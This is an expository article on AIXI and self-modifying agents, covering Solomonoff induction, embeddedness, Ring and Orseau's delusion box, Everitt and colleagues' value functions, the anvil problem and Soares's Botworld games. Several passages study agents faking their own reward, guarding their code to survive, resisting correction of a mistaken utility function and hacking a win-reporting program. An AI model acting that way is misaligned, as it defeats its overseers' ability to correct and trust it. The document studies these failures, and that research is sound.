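# AIXI and Self-Modification: Why a Bayesian Agent Lacks Evidence About What Follows a Change to Its Own Code

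## AIXI and what it assumes about itself

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power and no particular task. It uses the data it has received to predict what data would follow each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and treated it at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He combined two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how an agent can maximise reward when it knows the probabilities that govern its surroundings. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published between 1964 and 1978, supplies probabilities to use when the true ones are unknown.

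A computer running such an agent would have to store the agent's program, and the agent might find a way to rewrite it. Before doing so, the agent would have to predict what it would observe once different code was choosing its actions. How AIXI makes that prediction depends on the details of its definition.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's setting has no actions. A source emits bits one at a time, and a predictor gives a probability for the next one. To get these probabilities, take a universal Turing machine $U$ (an idealised computer that can run any program) and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior of a bit string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

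$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. Each program in the sum is a hypothesis about the source, and every extra bit of length halves its weight.

Suppose that only three programs exist, with the lengths below, and that the source has emitted 0101.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Share before any data | Share after 0101 | Next bit |
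|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 79% | 0% | – |
| 01 repeated forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 20% | 94% | 0 |
| 0101, then 1 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1% | 6% | 1 |

The first bit, 0, changes nothing, because all three programs output it. The second bit, 1, eliminates "0 forever", which had the largest weight. The other two programs keep their weights of 1/32 and 1/512, which become 16/17 and 1/17 when rescaled to sum to one, so the predictor gives the next bit a 94% chance of being 0. When each program outputs one definite sequence, Bayes' rule either eliminates a program or leaves its weight unchanged before rescaling. (A hypothesis that gives only probabilities has its weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened.) The 16 to 1 ratio between the two remaining programs comes entirely from their lengths, because both output the same four bits seen so far.

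Under the real prior, $\xi(x0)+\xi(x1)$ is less than $\xi(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. It leaves a positive probability that the string is finite, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, and one reading of AIXI treats this missing probability as the agent's chance of death.

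### The AIXI equation

With actions, the exchange runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent outputs an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each history. A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that reads actions and writes percepts, with the restriction that no percept may depend on later actions. The universal prior becomes

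$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. The prior assigns probabilities to percepts for given actions, but not to the actions themselves. The programs $q$ are deterministic, but the prior also covers environments that involve chance. Hutter argues that this sum equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted mixture over all probabilistic environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below.

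AIXI's action at step $t$ is then

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would turn the whole action sequence into the whole percept sequence. The first $t-1$ actions and percepts are already fixed, so any program that contradicts them drops out, as "0 forever" did above. The bracket holds the total reward from now until step $m$, the horizon. Each sum over $e$ averages over what the agent might perceive, and each max picks the best action at that point. Because the max over $a_{t+1}$ is inside the sum over $e_t$, the plan may contain a different next action for each percept that might arrive. The arg max at the front returns a single action. The agent takes it, receives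 a percept, and repeats the calculation.

Future percepts and future actions are both unknown at step $t$, and the formula treats them differently. Percepts come under a sum, with weights from the prior. Actions come under a max and have no weights. The recursive form of the same calculation makes the difference plainer. Write $h$ for the history and $V^*(h)$ for the expected reward still to come:

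$$V^*(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,\big[\,r+V^*(hae)\,\big]$$

The $V^*$ on the right is the value of continuing to act by this very rule. Suppose that some other program were going to control the machine from the next step on, choosing action $a$ with probability $\rho(a\mid h)$. The value of the future would then be

$$V^{\rho}(h) = \sum_{a}\rho(a\mid h)\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,\big[\,r+V^{\rho}(hae)\,\big]$$

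and this can be much lower. If one step remains, with one action worth 1 and another worth 0, AIXI values the situation at 1. A successor that flipped a coin would earn 1/2 on average. AIXI's equation has no $\rho$ in it and no sum over the different programs that might turn out to be choosing.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a general definition of value that includes a factor for the policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action. But the optimal agent is the $\pi$ that maximises this expression, so the factor represents a choice the agent makes and never has to predict.

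This assumption does no harm within the model, because the same rule does choose at every later step. With a fixed final step $m$, the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plan. A small mismatch can arise if the horizon moves forward as time passes, because AIXI then looks further ahead tomorrow than it did when it made today's plan. Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the policies from successive steps can differ in this case. A change of controller could at most enter the calculation through the percepts, since a program $q$ can ignore the actions it reads and return the percepts that another controller would have produced. How much this indirect route allows became disputed in 2014.

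### What the convergence result covers

The case for trusting AIXI's predictions rests on a theorem that extends Solomonoff's own. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. If $\mu$ is computable, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+c$$

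where $c$ depends only on the choice of universal machine. The left side adds up, over an infinite future, the expected squared gap between the true probability of the percept that arrives and the probability AIXI gave it. The right side is finite, so the gap must shrink to zero (with probability one under $\mu$).

The proof uses the fact that $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so $\xi$ can never fall below $\mu$ by more than a factor of about $2^{K(\mu)}$, however long the history grows. The logarithm of the ratio $\mu/\xi$ is therefore at most roughly $K(\mu)\ln 2$. That logarithm splits into one term per step, and each step's expected squared error is at most half of that step's expected term, so the expected squared errors sum to at most about $\frac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$. For an environment with a 100-bit description, this bound is about 35, leaving $c$ aside. Each error of 0.1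 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, so the expected number of such errors over AIXI's entire existence is less than 3,500.

The bound holds whatever actions the agent takes. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof, since they enter only as conditions. The result also extends from single percepts to blocks of them, as long as the horizon stays bounded. But every term in the sum conditions on $a_t$, the action the agent took, so the guarantee is on-policy and does not cover actions the agent could have taken but did not. Leike and Hutter (2015) likewise note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take.

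A machine with two buttons shows how wide the gap can be. The green button gives a reward of 1/2 at every press. Two hypotheses agree about green but disagree about red. Under the "ruin" hypothesis, a 10-bit program, a single press of red gives no reward and permanently ends all reward from either button. Under the "jackpot" hypothesis, a 12-bit program, red gives a reward of 1 at every press. The two extra bits make jackpot four times less likely, so the agent assigns 80% to ruin and 20% to jackpot. With $m$ steps to go, pressing green throughout yields $m/2$, while switching to red yields an expected $m/5$, so the agent presses green. Both programs predicted the 1/2 it receives, so even after a million presses the odds are still four to one and the agent still chooses green.

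Now suppose jackpot is true. The agent's predictions about the percepts it receives are exactly right from the first step, so the left side of the theorem is zero, yet the agent loses half the available reward forever. It assigns a 20% probability to a reward that choosing red would certainly yield.

AIXI avoids testing red because its prior makes the test look ruinous, and only the test could correct the prior. If the ruin program gave no reward for red but left green working, a test press would sacrifice little reward, and by the same calculation AIXI would make one whenever more than four steps remained. The full hypothesis class contains infinitely many more programs than these two, which changes the arithmetic but does not remove the difficulty, because for any program that fits a history of green presses, others match it on green and differ on red.

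Hutter saw that AIXI's choices need not converge to the best ones, even when its predictions about the actions it takes converge to the truth. He called an environment uniform if AIXI's error about any alternative action is at most a constant multiple of its error about the action taken, and he observed that some relevant environments are not uniform. The button machine is not uniform because the error about green is 0 and the error about red is 0.8, and no multiple of 0 reaches 0.8. In Hutter's "heaven and hell" example, the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and two possible environments differ in which action leads to which reward. Any first action leads to zero reward forever in one of them, so no agent can do well in both. An action that replaces the agent's code is like the red button if the agent has never taken such an action.

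### AIXI's absence from its own hypotheses

No computer can run AIXI. A program can approximate $\xi(x)$ by running every program in parallel and adding up the weights of those whose output matches $x$. The total rises towards $\xi(x)$, but there is no general way to tell how far it still has to rise, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print another symbol. Functions that a program can approximate from below in this way are called "lower semicomputable", and AIXI's hypothesis class consists of the environments with this property.

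Choosing the best action is harder still. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI as originally defined is not even limit computable. A function is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, though the program may never signal that it has got there. AIXI fails to meet this standard for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly equal value, and establishing that they tie can be impossible in finite time. Second, with an infinite horizon, the original value function conditions on the percepts never ceasing. A version of AIXI that uses the recursive value function and accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable.

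AIXI is therefore missing from the class of hypotheses it reasons over, and no program $q$ in the sum contains an exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter attribute this to the fact that AIXI maximises over its actions rather than sampling them from the distribution it believes in, which puts it at a higher level of incomputability than any environment it considers.

For most purposes this doesn't matter. A hypothesis about a chessboard takes the agent's moves as input and doesn't need to compute them. It matters when percepts depend on how the agent's own machinery works, as they would if AIXI had a camera pointed at its own memory or played against a second AIXI. The true environment can then lie outside the class, and the convergence theorem, which requires $\mu$ to be inside it, no longer applies. Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents typically do well only if the truth is among their hypotheses.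 They regard this assumption as weak in AIXI's case because the class is so large. That is reasonable for chessboards, but much less so for a world that includes AIXI itself.

Hutter also designed a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only candidate policies that are programs of length at most $l$ and run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, a candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. To prevent inflated estimates from distorting the choice of action, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the candidates for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it then runs all the remaining candidates, assigns a rating of zero to any that exceeds $t$ steps, and performs the action of the candidate with the highest estimate. There are about $2^l$ candidates, or roughly $10^{30}$ when $l$ is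 100 bits, so each cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. The proof search happens only once, but it adds a huge number of steps.

Hutter proves that, measured by these justified claims, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose claims can be justified by a short enough proof. But AIXItl needs far more than $t$ steps per cycle, so it exceeds the limits it sets for its candidates. The standard for a candidate's claim is also odd, because it is the reward the candidate would earn if it kept control until the horizon, while AIXItl may pass control to a different candidate in the next cycle. Hutter lists as an open problem that a candidate must be able to continue a strategy that another one started.

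### The agent-environment boundary

In Hutter's formal picture, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The agent-environment boundary is this picture's assumption that the agent's computation lies outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The literature often calls this assumption Cartesian dualism, after Descartes' separation of mind and matter. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing him. AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

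A physical machine has no such protection, because its processor and memory are part of the same world as everything it acts on. It is an embedded agent, meaning that its environment computes it and events in that environment can alter its computations. A self-modifying action is one that changes the code or hardware that computes the agent's later actions. Examples are overwriting the file that contains the planning program and moving a robot arm to pull a chip out of the robot's own circuit board.

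In Hutter's two-tape model, no action can change the agent's own code, because an action is only a symbol that the environment reads, and the environment cannot touch the agent's work tape. Once someone builds the agent, such a change becomes possible, and a command to overwrite the planner is one more value that $a_t$ can take. AIXI's equation weighs the percepts that might follow, as it does for any other action, and then maximises over $a_{t+1}$ as though the old planner would still be choosing.

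Hutter recognized that having a body creates problems for the model. In a short discussion of "mortal embodied agents", he describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops and receives zero reward from then on. The robot has too little time to learn to look after itself, so he concludes that an autonomous robot needs enough built-in ability to survive, much as animals rely on reflexes and a guarded childhood.

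## Models in which the agent is told what a code change does, 2011 to 2016

AIXI's equation has no term for a successor, meaning whatever program controls the machine after a self-modifying action. Between 2011 and 2016, several researchers wrote value formulas that include one. Evaluating a code change with such a formula requires information about which code will run next, what that code will do, and what percepts will follow. The models differ in how much of this the agent has to predict from its history and how much the designer builds in.

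### Code that the environment can edit

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), started from agents modelled closely on AIXI and let the environment read but not change their code. They then posed the "Simpleton Gambit", in which the environment offers the agent more reward than it could get any other way if it rewrites itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. A utility maximiser accepts, as LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* notes, but an agent that wrongly believes it is facing the gambit ends up with very little, because it can no longer choose its actions. If the agent now receives 1/2 per step, and would receive 1 after accepting a genuine offer or 0 after accepting a false one, it should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine. The thought experiment doesn't specify how the agent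 would get that probability.

A companion paper from the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment write to the code as well. The code sits inside the environment, but an external, infinitely fast device executes it. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action together with a proposed text for its next program. The environment returns an observation $o''$ and the program $c$ that will actually run, which may be the old program, the proposed one or something else. The original program picks the action $a$ with the highest value

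$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\big],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's belief about the environment, which for AIXI would be the universal prior. The utility function $u$ assigns a number to each history (for a reward-seeking agent, the latest reward), and $w$ sets how much each future step counts. AIXI's equation takes a max over the next action, but this one uses $c(h')$, the action that the new program outputs when run on the new history. The old program still scores that action by its own utility function.

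The agent therefore doesn't need to guess how a successor would behave, because the formula runs the successor's code, with no limit on computation. The agent uses $\rho$ to predict which program the environment will install.

Ring and Orseau combined editable code with a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent's inputs. Part of each action is a small program that the box applies to the incoming observation, so the agent can replace that observation with any other. They compared four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

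| Agent | Source of utility | With the box, code safe | With the box, code editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | Sets its reward to 1 permanently | Guards its code so that the reward stays at 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, preferably soon | Fakes the observations that count as success | Finds a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
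| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Guards its code, but the box hides threats from it |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the environment | Avoids constant use of the box | Guards its code in order to go on learning |

The reward-seeking agent does not initially know that part of its action programs a box. It uses the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If that average is 1/2, the threshold is 2/3. The paper assumes that the agent has already explored enough to raise this probability as high as the argument requires.

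The paper's main result is that the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like a "survival agent", which gets utility 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. The argument depends on narrow conditions. Only two programs can ever run: the original, and a simpleton that repeats one action and sets the box to output 0. The agent still receives the true observation alongside the faked reward. Its belief $\rho$ is the true environment, so it has nothing to learn. Under these conditions, the original program always sets its reward to 1 and the simpleton always receives 0. Reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility function and the same best actions.

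This agent knows which actions would turn it into the simpleton only because it starts with a perfect description of the environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly and, in the limit, identically. They did not prove this, and they call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems.

Another of their statements gives a reason for doubt. Suppose action 1 is harmless, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. Once a learning survival agent considers this hypothesis likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent never finds out. This is the same problem as in the red button example, except that the agent is avoiding deletion instead of lost reward. It can leave the learning agent permanently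 worse off than the fully informed one.

### When the environment computes the agent

The external device disappears in the model that Orseau and Ring proposed in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* in 2012. There the environment computes the agent, and the agent's program is just a set of bits on the environment's tape. Orseau described the idea in an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Take a block of memory on some computer in a realistic environment, and ask which initial setting of its bits gives the highest utility over the expected future. In symbols,

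$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

where $\pi_1$ is the initial program, $\pi_t$ is what the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ weights the steps. The limit $l$ is the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write.

The formula maximises only once, over the initial program, and then averages over what the environment might do. Actions and percepts no longer appear as separate quantities. If the program later rewrites itself, the rewrite is an event in the environment, which $V$ already includes. Orseau and Ring concluded that only the processes that set the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice" (though the programmers are part of the environment too). The agent need not contain the utility function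 used in $V$ to rank it.

They gave the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The initial program sets the cells in one small square, and utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and if the square is large enough, that program may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

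The chosen program can learn, but the choice among programs depends on $\rho$, so whoever solves the equation must have $\rho$ before the program starts. No program is a safe choice for every $\rho$. Orseau and Ring observed that once the environment contains the agent's code, every reward-seeking agent has some environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents a reward of 1. They suggested using a universal prior biased by whatever relevant knowledge people have, and they admitted that "we greatly lack insight into" the true $\rho$.

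*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework includes no way to compute $\rho$ from observations, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes, and concludes that the framework can't be the basis of a solution for embedded agents. That seems right if the aim is an agent that works out for itself what a code change would do. Orseau and Ring wanted to define the best program, and the missing learning rule matters less for that purpose. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau had already answered a similar complaint in the interview, where he told critics who found the framework too hard to use that they should blame the real world.

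*Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model but has the agent itself decide about changes. The agent approves a self-modification only if it can prove that the change is safe. It learns about its successor by deduction, so it needs no experience of running the new code. The strength of the proof system is hard to set, because an agent that can trust its successors' reasoning too freely has an inconsistent system and may approve obviously bad changes, while one that can trust them too little rejects obviously good ones. A proof also needs premises about the hardware and the world around it, which deduction alone can't supply.

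### Agents that choose their next policy or utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the modification part of the action. In their first model, each action pairs a world action, such as a chess move, with the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A fixed table links names to policies. Some policies must be unnamed, because policies are functions into the set of actions and there are always more such functions than actions. In their second model, the agent instead picks its next utility function, and its next policy is whichever is optimal for that function. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's powers in both models by letting it make any available modification at any time.

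How the agent behaves then depends on how it computes value. Let $\pi$ and $u$ be the current policy and utility function, let $\pi'$ and $u'$ be the ones that action $a$ installs, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues compared three definitions:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u'(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big]\\
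Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the same kind of value for the action that $\pi$ picks after $h$. The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it assumes that the newly installed policy will choose, as in Ring and Orseau's formula with $c(h')$. AIXI resembles the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed with a dualistic view are typically of this kind.

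They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. As a numerical example, suppose that each game is one step, a win is worth 1, any other result is worth 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. A constant utility of $x$ per game is then worth $10x$ in total. With its original utility function, the agent wins 60% of its games. The replacement takes effect after the current game, and from then on every move is equally good to the agent. Suppose that it then plays at random, wins 10% of its games and does not change its utility function again.

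| Value function | Value of keeping $u$ | Value of installing "always 1" | Choice | True value by the original $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs it | 1.5 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 1.5 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps $u$ | 6 |

The 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the current game and $0.9\times1$ for all the random games after it. The hedonistic agent gets 10 because it counts every game as a success, whoever wins. The ignorant agent values both options equally because it expects to go on playing as well as before.

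Two theorems generalise these failures. For a hedonistic agent, the policy of always installing "always 1" is optimal in every situation, since it reaches the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For an ignorant agent, changing only the modification part of an action never changes the action's value, so an optimal ignorant policy may damage its own code at any step. Either agent can perform arbitrarily badly as measured by its original utility function.

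The positive theorem concerns the realistic agent. Suppose that the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function, and that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depend on modifications. Then at every step $t$, on every history $h$ that the agent's own actions can lead to,

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

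where $\pi_t$ is the policy in force at that step and the subscript 1 means that the original utility function does the scoring. In words, whatever policy the agent has switched to picks an action exactly as good, by the original standard, as the one $\pi_1$ would have picked.

The proof is by induction, starting from the first action, which is optimal by assumption. Suppose the action at step $t$ is also optimal but installs a policy that would choose badly after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the action's expected value. The same world action paired with $\pi_1$ would have been strictly better, which contradicts the assumption that the action at step $t$ is optimal.

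Everitt and colleagues call such policies "essentially" non-modifying because the agent may still swap its code for a version that does equally well, such as a faster one. The result is on-policy, so an installed policy may behave badly on histories that the agent's actions never reach. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, but this also holds for ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It does not rule out the chess agent hacking the program that reports its wins, because that changes the agent's percepts and not its utility function. It also does not cover changes that someone else makes to the agent.

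Everitt and colleagues call their realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because they define its value function as the expected original utility with the effects of modification included. Realistic agents also have drawbacks. They resist correction if the original utility function was a mistake, and they may delete a built-in exploration routine because exploring lowers expected utility.

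### What each model leaves to be learned

The realistic chess agent can compute 1.5 because it knows that the command installs "always 1" and which policy follows. Everitt and colleagues build both facts into the definition of an action, so their agent has nothing to learn about what a modification does to its code. They also assume that percepts depend only on the history of world actions and percepts, so a modification can affect the world only through the successor's moves. The agent can predict the results with the beliefs it already uses for its own moves. The agent still has to learn how the world responds to those moves, including moves it has never tried.

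Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as a case of self-modification. In their model, the rover's action would explicitly name the damaged policy. A real rover would have to learn that hitting the rock damages the computer, and what the damaged computer then does. They acknowledge this gap in their conclusion and call a general ability to learn such consequences an important next step.

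In the 2012 space-time model, $\rho$ contains the effect of every code change, and the programmers must supply $\rho$ before the agent exists. The equivalence between the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent also assumes that the agent starts with the true environment. Ring and Orseau's learning agents are the only ones here that must predict from their history which program the environment will install after a given action. They are still given that program's behavior, because the formula runs its code. Their history also contains little evidence about replacement, because as long as the original program has stayed in control, every percept has returned that same program. The original program can read a record of what happened under different code only if the environment later restores that program, as it does after the one-step deletion.

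## The 2014 dispute over whether AIXI can represent a change to its own code

Everitt and colleagues' agent has a table that links each modification to the policy it installs. AIXI has no such table, so its predictions about a code change must come from the hypotheses in its mixture. In 2014, contributors to the discussion site LessWrong, several of them pseudonymous, argued over whether any of those hypotheses describes such a change. Neither side produced a theorem. Cole Wyeth later looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and couldn't find one, which led to the 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter.

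### Bensinger's argument and the anvil

In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger, who was affiliated with MIRI, argued that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its future behaviour depends on a physical object that can change. He credited the core of the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He wrote the post as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

Xia's first defence is that AIXI only lacks data. Engineers could attach a scanner that reports the state of each of the machine's transistors as a 0 or a 1. AIXI would then learn how the states of its hardware relate to everything else it perceives, and the best programs in its mixture would include a description of that hardware.

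Bensinger accepts that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings correctly, but the readings are percepts like any others. Suppose AIXI predicts that a magnet will flip some of the cells that store its history. It can correctly predict the scanner's next reading, but it still assumes that its next action will be the best one given the true history, because its equation computes every future action that way. The real planner would be working from a false record and might act differently. More scanner data would improve AIXI's prediction about the cells but would not change its assumption about the action.

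The best-known illustration is the "anvil problem", Yudkowsky's name for the case of a robot running AIXI that drops an anvil on its own computer. AIXI's calculation includes percepts and actions for every step up to the horizon, including the steps after the anvil lands. Bensinger guesses at what AIXI might predict for those steps, without deriving the predictions from the prior. If all its percepts have come from a laboratory, it might predict more of the laboratory. If it has learned that grit on the camera lens blurs its view, it might predict a clearer view once the camera is gone. It might even predict that it could lift heavier objects without its clumsy robot body. In all of these predictions, AIXI is still choosing actions after the computer is destroyed.

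Bensinger overstates his case when he also claims that AIXI can't predict its own death. Wyeth pointed out in a much later comment on Bensinger's post that standard AIXI does consider histories that end, which it represents with the missing probability in its semimeasure. AIXI doesn't need a special hypothesis about death to avoid it, either. One of the three anonymous AIXI researchers whose comments Bensinger collected saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with the worst possible reward. Either prediction gives AIXI a reason to avoid the anvil. Bensinger's further argument, that AIXI would give such hypotheses too little weight, is about the prior and not about what AIXI can represent.

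Bensinger's comparison with human reasoning fits the representational claim better. A person who has never taken a hallucinogen can watch others take one and conclude that it would alter his mind too, because he counts himself as one of them. AIXI can model those people's brains as well as anyone can, if brains are computable. But it has no exact model of an AIXI, so two identical AIXIs could never fully model each other. Bensinger concludes that neither could apply what happened to the other directly to itself.

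A commenter called matheist questioned this conclusion with a thought experiment. Several copies of AIXItl are in a room with cameras and mirrors, and each copy reads the others' percepts through a cable. The simplest program that predicts all these percepts might treat every machine in the room alike, including the one whose percepts it has to predict. If an anvil then crushed one machine and its percepts turned to garbage, the program would predict garbage for any other machine under an anvil. The program could therefore give AIXItl a reason to avoid anvils without containing an exact copy of AIXItl.

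Bensinger traced the problem to the fixed rule that connects AIXI's hypotheses to its experience. AIXI can consider any program, but the percept at step $t$ is always whatever the program prints at step $t$. He wanted an agent that could also compare accounts of which physical events in a modelled world are its own computations and sensations. He called these accounts "phenomenological bridge hypotheses" but had no formal version of them. When Xia objects that the alternative might be even more flawed than AIXI, Bensinger calls the worry completely reasonable.

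### Soares's two games

In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014), Nate Soares looked for a precise example of failure. He described a game in Botworld, a simulated grid in which each robot's program is stored in registers that other robots can inspect.

The Precommitment game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. The player programs Rob and scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Rob can't take Omega's cargo by force, because Omega has shields. Omega will trade, though, if it can verify in advance that Rob is going to hand over the \$1. To win, Rob has to do the following:

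1. Move right, into Omega's cell.
2. Set its registers so that they commit it to dropping its cargo.
3. Drop the \$1, while Omega drops the \$100.
4. Pick up the \$100.
5. Move left, back home.

Omega reads only the first eight registers, R0 to R7, and looks for one particular arrangement, rather than simulating Rob's program, which may be enormous. It may therefore turn away honest robots that have committed themselves in some other way, but no robot can fool it.

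| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| R0, R1, R2 | The running program, its input and its output |
| R3 | Nothing |
| R4 | The command "Drop 0" |
| R5 | A wait loop, followed by an instruction to run R6 |
| R6 | Instructions to copy R4 into R2 and then run R7 |
| R7 | A wait loop, followed by any code at all |

Botworld empties the output register, R2, just before it runs a robot's program at each step. A program can therefore stay idle until the next step by putting a command in R2 and looping until R2 is empty. Because of this wait loop, the arrangement in the table guarantees that Rob will output "Drop 0" at the next step and do nothing else during it. Afterwards, R7 can start any program stored in the remaining registers.

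Soares supposes that Rob runs AIXItl in the obvious way, with percepts arriving in R1 and actions leaving through R2. AIXItl can't be expected to win on its first attempt, so he has it play the game repeatedly and preserves its registers between rounds. Its reward is the value of the cargo in the left cell if Rob ends there, and zero otherwise.

With enough rounds, AIXItl might learn exactly what Omega looks for, and it can output "Drop 0" at step 3, as a winning robot does. But its actions determine only what goes into R2. Its planner still occupies the program registers, so Omega's check fails and Omega keeps the \$100. The best AIXItl can do is finish at home with its original \$1. A larger AIXItl would do no better, because none of its actions changes R3 to R7. Soares wrote a very small program that wins every time by following the five steps, though he granted that such a fixed routine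 is hardly a rational agent.

His second game, HeatingUp, doesn't require anyone to read the agent's code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Each cell gives Rob's payoff first.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a heavy computation, which heats up Rob's hardware. Omega measures the temperature and defects whenever Rob heats up. A robot that stays cool and cooperates earns 2. AIXItl runs its huge set of candidate programs even in cycles where it ends up cooperating, so it is always hot and earns 1. To earn 2, it would have to switch off its own planner for the whole game.

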